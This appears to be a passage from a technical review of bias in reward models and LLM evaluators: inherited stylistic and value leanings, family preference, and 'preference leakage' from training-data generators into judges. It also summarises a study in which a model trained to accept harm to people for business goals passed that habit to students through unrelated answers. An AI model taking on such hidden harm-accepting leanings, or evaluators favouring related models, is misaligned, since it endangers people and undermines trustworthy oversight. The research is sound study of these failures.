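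Some of this amplification arises because the study counts which response scores higher and ignores the margin. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% share of the labels corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 in score. But if two responses are otherwise identical, a reward model that has learned exactly this bonus will score the one with jargon higher every time, so a slight skew in the labels can appear as a very strong preference. In reinforcement learning, though, the effect of even a small bonus can accumulate.

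An inherited leaning isn't always an error. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did the people in the study, and models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The preference for vagueness is harder to trace to the labels. In the training data, vagueness correlated with being chosen about as much as it did for people in the controlled test, yet the reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did. They may have learned this from another feature that often accompanies vagueness, or inherited it from their base models.

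Retraining gives more direct evidence that changing the preference data changes a reward model's leanings. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The average gap between the reward models' and people's preference for the features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the training overcorrected.

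The base models stayed the same, so the new pairs must have caused the change. But the experiment didn't compare labellers. The original labels came from a mixture of existing datasets, and a fixed rule determined which response won in each new pair.

### Leanings towards the base model's line

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text from the model they were built on. For RewardBench 2, they had trained reward models starting from Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. They collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts and scored them with the reward models. Each reward model has its own scale, so they ranked the scores for each prompt and averaged the ranks.

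When different reward models ranked the same text, those built on Tülu ranked Tülu responses higher than those built on Llama or Qwen did. Likewise, Llama-based models ranked Llama text higher than the others did, and Qwen-based models ranked Qwen text higher. The differences were small but statistically significant.

Reward models built on Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct lean in different directions, even though both chat models were trained from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model. Their leanings must therefore come at least partly from the training after pretraining.

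The training data also affected the rankings, as reward models trained on the Tülu preference data ranked Tülu responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did. The lean towards the base model's text held for each dataset separately, so the two effects are at least partly independent.

Malik and colleagues give two reasons why the Tülu data would have this effect. First, some of its responses came from Tülu's own fine-tuned model, so the effect would come from the generators. Second, the institute also used the data to train the DPO version of Tülu. A chat model trained on GPT-4o's choices should write more of what GPT-4o prefers, and a reward model trained on the same choices should score that text highly. The apparent preference for Tülu would then come from the labeller.

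The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two datasets differ in labeller, generators, prompts and number of pairs. The Tülu data contains 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled, while the Skywork data has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

The data also affected what the reward models were good at. Across five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, reward models trained on the Tülu data scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factual questions than those trained on the Skywork data. The Skywork-trained models scored 7.4 to 22.4 points higher at spotting off-topic answers. On mathematics, the base model mattered more than the data, and reward models built on Qwen did best.

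### When the reward model and chat model come from different lines

The choice of base model can have serious consequences in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used their reward models to train Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8B model with proximal policy optimization, a method in which the chat model writes responses and adjusts towards those that score well. The table's last column shows the model's average over nine tests after this training, up or down from 54.1 before it. "Best of 16" shows the average over seven tests when the reward model picked one of 16 responses from the chat model without this training. Where several reward models fit a row, the table gives the range.

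| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Both | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

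The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking among finished responses and the worst at training the chat model. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score improved the chat model by only 0.4 points. As a control, the team also trained some reward models on data with reversed preferences, and one of these brought the chat model's score to 56.4, the same as the best Llama-based reward model did. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't bring the Llama-based reward models up to the level of the others.

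Changing the preference data had a smaller effect. With a Tülu base, reward models trained only on the Skywork data did two or three points worse than the others. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts in the Skywork data and those used in reinforcement learning.

The experiment doesn't show why a different model line does so much harm. A lean towards another model's text could be part of the reason, but the measured lean was slight and the loss was several points. Only three of the reward models had a Llama base, and none had a Qwen base because Qwen splits text into tokens differently. A developer who chooses a reward model for its benchmark score may end up with a poorly trained chat model.

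### Sensitivity to a model's style

Ranking the output of eight models shows whether a reward model favours particular authors. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead measured how typical a response is of a given model, whoever wrote it. For a language model $m$, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, they calculated

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)}\sum_{t}\log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

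This is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the response per byte of text. Like perplexity, it measures how predictable the text is, but dividing by bytes makes it comparable between models that use different tokens. Since some text is predictable for every model, the team subtracted the median over the other models in a panel of ten:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{k \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_k(y \mid x)$$

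If a response gets −0.60 from Qwen2.5 7B and a median of −0.70 from the other nine models, then $\Delta s$ is +0.10 and the response is more typical of Qwen2.5 7B than of the others. The last step is to compute the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward model's scores. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to score text higher when it is typical of model $m$.

The panel contained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the responses were 4,800 answers from 24 models to real users' prompts. For the five reward models in the study, the average absolute correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.12. Squaring the correlations suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.37, with the largest accounting for about 14% of the variation. The table shows four of the ten styles.

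| Reward model | Base model | Qwen2.5 7B style | Llama 3.1 8B style | Gemma 2 9B style | Llama 2 13B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.27 | +0.11 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa v3 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.23 | +0.14 |

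All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5 7B, whatever their base model was. The correlation with the base model's own style was only +0.06 for the reward model built on Qwen3 8B and −0.05 for the one built on Qwen3 0.6B. These results don't look like a simple preference for the base model's text.

Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up these preferences from their training data, since text from all three families is common in public preference datasets. With so few reward models, the results are only a weak sign that training data matters more than the base model. The first two Skywork reward models share a training pipeline but have different bases, and their correlations differ by about 0.05 on average across the ten styles. The Allen Institute's reward model has the same base as the first Skywork model but different training data, and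 their correlations differ by about 0.09. However, the two Qwen-based Skywork models, which differ mainly in size, are almost as far apart, at 0.08.

As with perplexity, the correlations may also partly reflect quality, because the study adjusts for how predictable a response is in general but not for how good it is. Even so, Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may help explain why reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and chat model come from the same model line. Their results give this limited support, since the reward models they tested didn't consistently favour the style of their own base model.

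### Value leanings from pretraining

Some leanings come from the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score a long list of possible one-word answers to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals (success, freedom), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, friends).

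Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. On average, five of the ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest concerned communion and none concerned agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

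The difference was present before any preference training for the reward model. When the researchers looked at the probabilities that the underlying chat models assigned to the same words, they found the same pattern, and it was also in the pretrained versions. To compare two chat models over their whole vocabulary, they gave each word the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. Between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the team tried, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

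Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from these two small models, using the same data and settings. On the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap in values narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. On subsets of another collection, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset made little difference.

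Even that many pairs may not always be enough. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 pairs they still differed from both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based ones. Another group trained Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a clear gap remained between them. The group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

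Because the data and settings were the same, this is strong evidence that the base model caused the difference. But the test relies only on one-word answers to unusual questions, which preference data rarely covers, so training may have included few examples that could change them. A leaning about bullet points or length might fade much sooner, because many pairs differ in those features.

For some other traits, the choice of base model seems to matter less. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' votes for legal advice. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before the same answer, and a reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored the "woman" version higher about 90% of the time. All seven base models they compared, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, produced reward models with strong preferences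 among gender prefixes, so the researchers concluded that these preferences came from the data.

The size of the preferences is limited evidence for this because it doesn't show that the seven reward models favoured the same prefix. Base models trained on similar web text could also share an association before they are trained on any votes. The votes came from people, so developers can learn little from the experiment about what a model would pass on as a labeller.

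### Isolating the labeller

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that labels alone can carry a labeller's unrelated traits to the trained model, though the effect was uneven. It is much less clear how much of an ordinary labeller's taste in prose, or its preference for outputs from its own model family, passes to the classifier. The table shows what changed in each of the most relevant comparisons.

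| Comparison | Labeller | Generators | Base model | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, two datasets | Changed | Changed | Same | Ranking of eight models' text |
| Malik and colleagues, three model lines | Same | Same | Changed | Ranking of eight models' text |
| Christian and colleagues, own training | Same | Same | Changed | Scores for single words |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, retraining | Fixed rule added | GPT-4o rewrites added | Same | Preference for five features |
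| He, Zhang and colleagues, two labellers | Changed | Same | Same | Chat model's test scores |
| Lambert and colleagues, five labellers | Changed | Same | Same | Chat model's test scores |

There is good evidence that base models and preference data each shape a classifier, but it is unknown how much of the data's effect comes from the labeller. The comparisons that changed only the labeller measured the chat model's test scores, which are weak evidence of its leanings. Where a comparison did measure a classifier's leanings, it changed something other than the labeller, or several things at once.

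An experiment that crossed labellers, generators and base models could measure it. Żatuchin crossed generators with the models that chose between their responses, but he studied only the choices, not a classifier trained on them. The full design needs three model families, A, B and C, each supplying a labeller, a generator and a base model. The generators give three sets of pairs: A against B, A against C, and B against C. Each labeller judges every pair, and each base model learns from every set of labels. This gives 27 combinations of labeller, pair set and base model.

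Every classifier then scores the same new responses from A and B. Let $W_A(l,g,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which A's response scores higher, for a classifier with labeller $l$, pairs $g$ and base model $b$. The labeller's effect is

$$L_A = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b}\big[W_A(A, AB, b) - W_A(C, AB, b)\big]$$

The two classifiers start from the same base model and learn from the same pairs of A and B responses, so only the labels differ. Labeller C comes from a different model family than A and B. If A's text wins 58% of comparisons when A labelled the data and 54% when C did, the labeller's effect is four percentage points. The effects of the base model and the response pairs could be measured in the same way, by changing one factor and holding the other two fixed. The design could also show whether a classifier learns a labeller's leaning more easily when its base model comes from the labeller's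 family.

The pairs must stay the same for every labeller, unlike in UltraFeedback and the experiments by He, Zhang and colleagues, where the ratings also determined the pairs. A difference between labellers A and C could reflect better judgement by one of them rather than bias. Human labels for some of the pairs would help distinguish the two explanations, because they would show how a classifier ranks the two families when it is trained on people's choices.

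Most estimates of family preference are no more than about 12 points, so the effect could be small, and each combination would need several training runs to distinguish it from chance. Three runs each would make 81 classifiers, fewer than the 120 reward models Malik and colleagues trained. The number of pairs should vary too, since Christian and colleagues found that the base model's influence shrank as the data grew. With 100,000 pairs in each set, the three labellers would make 900,000 judgements. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of one to two cents per pair, labelling would cost $9,000 to $18,000, excluding training.

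The experiment could also test leanings other than family preference. Hou and colleagues estimated how much length, citations and unique content affected each labeller's choices, and the same regression would work on a classifier's scores. Suppose a labeller favours long responses. If classifiers trained on its labels favour them more than classifiers trained on another labeller's, whatever the base model, the preference must have come through the labels. Lambert and colleagues' five labellers have already rated the same responses to 10,000 prompts, so a first test could be run without new ratings, by training reward models on the same pairs with each labeller's labels.

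## Preference leakage between training data and evaluation

A bias that a chat model picks up in training can also distort its test scores if the evaluator shares it. Suppose GPT-4o tends to open its answers with a one-line summary, and a small model trained on thousands of those answers learns to do the same. If GPT-4o also prefers such openings when it compares the small model's answers with a rival's, the small model wins some comparisons that it would lose with an unrelated evaluator.

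*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) named and measured this problem. The paper defines leakage as what occurs when an evaluator related to the generator, the model that produced the training data, gives the student, the model trained on that data, higher scores than an unrelated evaluator of equal ability would. Unlike in self-preference, the evaluator compares text that other models wrote.

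The study, which Li and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers three ways the generator and evaluator can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, because developers either fine-tuned one to make the other or trained one on the other's text. Or they can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and share much of their design and training data. Inheritance is the hardest to check from outside, since developers often don't disclose where their training text came from.

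### The preference leakage score

The score compares two students, A and B. Student A learned from generator A and student B from generator B, and both generators also serve as evaluators. Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins against the other student when $j$ is the evaluator. The score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(A,A) - M_A}{M_A} + \frac{W(B,B) - M_B}{M_B}\right)$$

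where $M_A$ is the average of the two win rates that student A receives, one from each evaluator, and $M_B$ is the same average for student B.

Suppose evaluator A gives student A a win rate of 60% and evaluator B gives it 45%. The average is 52.5%, and the rate from evaluator A, the related evaluator, is 7.5 points above it, which is 14.3% of the average. If there are no ties, student B wins the remaining comparisons, 40% with evaluator A and 55% with evaluator B. Its average is 47.5%, and the rate from evaluator B is 7.5 points above it, which is 15.8% of the average. The score is the mean of 14.3% and 15.8%, or 15%.

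Without ties, the formula reduces to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{d}{4m(1-m)}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two win rates for student A and $m$ is their average. When the students are about equally good, $m$ is near 0.5 and the score nearly equals the gap, so 15% means that the evaluators' win rates differ by about 15 points. When one student is much better, the score exaggerates the gap. With $m = 0.8$, the same 15 points would give a score of 23%.

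The score doesn't use human judgments as a reference, so it can't show which evaluator is wrong. In the example, evaluator A might overrate its student by 15 points while evaluator B is fair, or each might overrate its own student by 7.5 points.

A positive score can arise without favouritism. Suppose people would prefer student A to student B 70% of the time. If evaluator A judges as people do and evaluator B guesses at random, they give student A win rates of 70% and 50%, and the score is 21%. If evaluator A guesses and evaluator B judges as people do, the score is −21%. The definition rules this out by requiring evaluators of equal ability, but calculating the score does not test whether they meet that requirement.

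### Results for the same model

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students on Arena-Hard's 500 difficult questions and AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 instructions.

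On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. Each evaluator therefore preferred its own student, and the preference leakage score was 18.4%. The table shows averages over both tests and includes the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the team added later.

| Generators and evaluators | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
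|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The team resampled the Arena-Hard questions for the three original pairs. Both pairs that included Gemini had scores clearly above zero, while the scores for the GPT-4o and Llama pair were indistinguishable from zero. The exact sizes are less certain, because rewording the evaluation prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The effect also appears in Chinese. With Qwen3 8B as the base model, the same two evaluators produced an average score of 32.1% with Chinese training data and tests, compared with 25.7%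 in English.

A score near zero doesn't prove that both evaluators are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama both rate the same style highly, each will favour it in the other's student as well as its own, and this shared bias cancels out of the score. Models from different families can be similar in this way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that evaluators gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, and the correlation was significant for every evaluator in the study.

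The results also don't fit a fixed bonus that each evaluator gives its own student. If a pair's score were roughly the sum of two such bonuses, the three original pairs with the Mistral students would imply bonuses of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. A check against three human annotators' comparisons of answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions found the same order, with Gemini the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. But the pairs with Claude don't fit, because Claude's bonus would have to be about +7 when paired with GPT-4o and −8 when paired with Gemini. Leakage seems to depend on the combination of models, so a developer can't infer it for a new pair from results for either model alone.

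### Inheritance and families

To save money, the team ran most of its further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between generator and evaluator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

To test whether leakage is inherited, the team had the original students write new answers and trained fresh Mistral models on them. GPT-4o and Gemini then evaluated this second generation. These models had never trained directly on text from either evaluator, but the leakage score stayed close to its original level. A developer who trains on text from a small open model could therefore get an inflated result if that model was itself trained on the evaluator's text.

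The family tests used the original students but different models as evaluators. The leakage score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to larger differences in design and training data. The older models' weaker judgement may also have contributed. An evaluator that guesses on half the pairs shows only half its bias, so 2.8% could understate the leakage between two strong models from different series.

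### Writing the training data or only labelling it

In all these experiments, the related model wrote the text that the student learned to imitate. A labeller has less influence, because it only chooses between responses. To test labelling, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written conversations. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose the better of two responses to each prompt in a sample from UltraFeedback, and used DPO to train a separate student on each model's choices. They also tried putting four of a generator's answers in the prompt as examples, without further training.

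| Role of the related model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Chose between responses for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Wrote four examples for the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Labelling produced less than a quarter as much leakage as writing answers did. Li and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models memorise less of their training data when they learn from pairs. Labels may also leak less because they contain less information. A written answer can carry its author's style across hundreds of tokens, while a label records one choice between two texts that the labeller didn't write.

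The two labellers also probably agreed on most pairs, so only a minority of the labels could make the students differ. In the writing experiment, nearly every answer would have differed between the two sets.

But the comparison changes both the related model's role and the training method. The team didn't use DPO on pairs that included responses written by the related model, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from DPO and how much from removing that model's text from the data. Many real pipelines fall between the two cases. GPT-4o both labelled the Tülu 3 preference data and wrote some of the responses, so the leakage could be above 5.2% even though the training used DPO.

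The 5.2% comes from one base model and one pair of labellers. For GPT-4o and Llama, which showed almost no leakage, rewording the prompt moved the Arena-Hard score from −1.5% to 4.5% and the AlpacaEval score from 1.4% to −1.2%. Compared with these shifts, 7.7% on Arena-Hard looks like a real effect, but 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 might not be.

Even a score of 2.7% could change a ranking. If both evaluators are equally biased, that score corresponds to about 1.4 extra points in each student's win rate. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0.

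A later experiment on a different trait also found that writing answers has more influence than scoring them. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, one to accept the risk of harm more readily when a business goal conflicts with people's safety and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. Smaller models trained on these answers picked up the decision habits of the version that wrote them, although the answers had nothing to do with safety.

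In a second test, the smaller models wrote their own answers and the Qwen3 versions only scored them. The table shows how often the students avoided harm in test scenarios.

| Student and training | Harm-avoiding source | Harm-accepting source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, source wrote the answers | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, source scored the answers | 35.8% | 28.4% | 7.4 |
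| Granite 4.1 8B, source wrote the answers | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, source scored the answers | 42.5% | 33.4% | 9.1 |

The difference passed on by scoring was between a quarter and two fifths as large as the difference passed on by writing. The scores came from the probabilities that the larger model assigned to the student's text, so they held far more information than a choice between two responses. An ordinary preference label might transfer less than these scores did. The effect was also weaker when the source was a Mistral model, and Granite students of the Mistral model barely differed.

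Tang and Yen measured decisions, not an evaluator's ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether a related evaluator would reward the leanings students absorb.

### What makes leakage larger

Developers rarely train on text from a single model. To imitate a mixed dataset, Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and took 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the related generator. The rest came either from people or from various other models. The leakage score rose with the related generator's share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Mixing in other data should therefore reduce leakage but not eliminate it.

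Student size mattered less. In the Qwen3 family, the average score was 31.8% for the 0.6B model and 25.6% for the 14B model, and in the Llama 3 family it fell from 26.8% at 1B to 23.4% at 8B. Qwen2.5 was less regular, with its highest score, 35.4%, at 3B. Li and colleagues suspect that small models learn mainly the features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. Test-set contamination, by contrast, usually affects larger models more, because they memorise more individual items.

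Leakage also varied with the type of question. It was lowest in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and higher in programming and writing. Among the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts, leakage was higher for judgements about fairness than for judgements about completeness. GPT-4o, one of the evaluators under study, sorted both the questions and the reasons. Self-preference follows a similar pattern.

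### Recognition and style

An evaluator can apparently favour its student without recognising it. Li and colleagues asked the three evaluators whether a response came from a model trained on their own data, or which of two responses did.

| Evaluator | Correct on single responses | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

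Most of these results are close to chance. Llama's 29.8% on pairs is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have been able to tell the texts apart but attributed them to the wrong model. After training on the students' responses, BERT, a small text classifier, identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' texts therefore contain clear traces of their generators, even though the evaluators couldn't identify them when asked.

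To find out which traces matter, the team had Qwen3 8B rewrite the responses before evaluation. Each rewrite was meant to remove one kind of feature while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as an evaluator because the older model was no longer available.

| Responses | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
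| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or formatting cut the leakage score by nearly half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Part of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, because passing every response through the same small model makes the responses more alike. A rewrite that didn't target any particular feature would have measured this effect. The experiment is still good evidence that evaluators respond partly to presentation, though more than half of the leakage remained after every rewrite.

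Cleaning the training data may be harder than cleaning the test responses. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the answers before training, and the students still took on the source's leanings, sometimes along with new leanings from the rewriter. The researchers also looked for positions where the two Qwen3 versions would have continued the same text with different words. These positions made up about 2% of the text and often fell on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them from training reduced the gap between students by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5, compared with excluding the same number of random positions.

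Two versions of one model differ far more subtly than GPT-4o and Gemini do, so most leakage between different model families could still come from visible patterns in the text. But a developer can't assume that text is free of the generating model's preferences just because it shows no obvious trace of that model.

### Remedies

Li and colleagues tested remedies on human-labelled pairs, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. They measured error bias, which needs a human label for every pair:

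$$\text{Error bias} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts for the related model}}{\text{pairs the other model should win}} - \frac{\text{wrong verdicts for the other model}}{\text{pairs the related model should win}}$$

If GPT-4 wrongly favours the related model in 30 of 100 pairs which that model should lose, and wrongly favours the other model in 12 of 100 pairs which the other model should lose, the error bias is 18 percentage points. A fair evaluator makes both mistakes equally often and has an error bias of zero.

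| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all pairs | 20.7 |
| Correction based on similar pairs (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

Instructing the evaluator to be impartial did not help, which is unsurprising if it can't identify which responses come from its student. Contextual calibration worked best. It estimates the evaluator's bias from a held-out set of similar cases and adjusts the new verdict to compensate. Applying a single correction to all pairs made matters worse, perhaps because the bias differs between kinds of questions.

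It is not entirely clear what this experiment measured. According to the main text, each pair contains a response from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, both trained on text from GPT models. According to the appendix, the other response comes from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test at least partly measured how much GPT-4 favours its own text over the related model's.

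### Signs of leakage on public leaderboards

Li and colleagues compared model ranks on two public leaderboards: AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the evaluator, and LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the evaluator itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that preference leakage can do more harm than an evaluator's bias towards its own text.

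There is too little evidence for that. The comparison covered 41 models, but the Vicuna figure of 1.33 places is an average over only three of them, which moved four places in total. We can't tell whether 1.33 places is unusual without knowing the usual rank difference for unrelated models. AlpacaEval and LMArena also use different questions, which could change a model's rank by a place or two.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns of the same loop in search engine research, where it is called circularity. A ranking system learns from a language model's labels and is then scored by a language model. According to *Judging the Judges* (2025), Clarke and Dietz built a search system that followed the same method as the automatic evaluator in a public competition. The system consistently scored higher under automatic evaluation than when people judged its results. Because they designed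 it to match the evaluator, the result shows that circularity can inflate a score, but not how often that happens by accident. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many studies warn about the problem but few have tested it.

### Tests with newer models

The models in the original leakage experiments date from 2024 or earlier, apart from the Qwen3 students and Gemini 2.0. The closest test with current evaluators, in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent leakage. The team trained small models to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback. The team kept 200 for testing and fine-tuned Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the trained models' feedback on seven criteria, with GPT-6.1 Sol as an unrelated control.

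The team reasoned that if Claude favoured students trained on Claude's text, its marks for both students should rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training data grew. The table shows how much higher Claude's marks were than GPT-6.1 Sol's on three of the criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Student | 1,000 examples | 3,800 examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Qwen3 8B | 0.059 | 0.168 | +0.109 |
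| Correctness | Granite 4.1 8B | 0.200 | 0.148 | −0.053 |
| Completeness | Qwen3 8B | 0.002 | 0.074 | +0.071 |
| Completeness | Granite 4.1 8B | 0.112 | 0.076 | −0.036 |
| Safety | Qwen3 8B | 0.152 | 0.155 | +0.003 |
| Safety | Granite 4.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.152 | −0.066 |

Nine of the 14 changes across the seven criteria and both students were distinguishable from zero. Three of these went in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction, and no criterion showed the predicted change in both students. DeShong and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a bias towards the data generator's family.

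This result is weak evidence against leakage, mainly because Claude wrote all the training data at every size. Li and colleagues varied the related generator's share of the data, but here the share was always 100%. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model Claude's style, any leakage would already be present in the smallest condition and wouldn't grow with more data.

The study also cannot separate leakage from leniency. Claude gave both students higher marks for safety than GPT-6.1 Sol did at every size, which could mean that Claude favoured its own students or that it grades safety less strictly. Grading students trained on GPT-6.1 Sol's feedback for the same scenarios would help to separate the two, because a lenient grader would give them higher marks too.

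Other design features could have hidden an effect. The evaluators graded correctness and completeness against reference answers written by Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-6.1 Sol may also have rewarded feedback that resembled Claude's. The team trained each model only once per size, GPT-6.1 Sol was an outlier on several criteria, and no dental expert graded the responses.

The same study checked whether an evaluator favours a student built on a base model from its own family. Qwen3.8 27B and Granite 4.2 30B each graded both students, with Gemma 4 31B as the control. Neither showed a detectable preference for the student from its own family. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction. Qwen3.8 favoured the Granite student on correctness more than Gemma did.

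Other recent results concern models evaluating text they wrote themselves, so they bear on leakage only indirectly. *JailNewsBench* (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 evaluate generated news, and found no significant difference between scores from the model that wrote the news and scores from a different model. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each scored explanations made with its own model about 0.05 higher for task accuracy than the other evaluator did, but description quality showed no such pattern.

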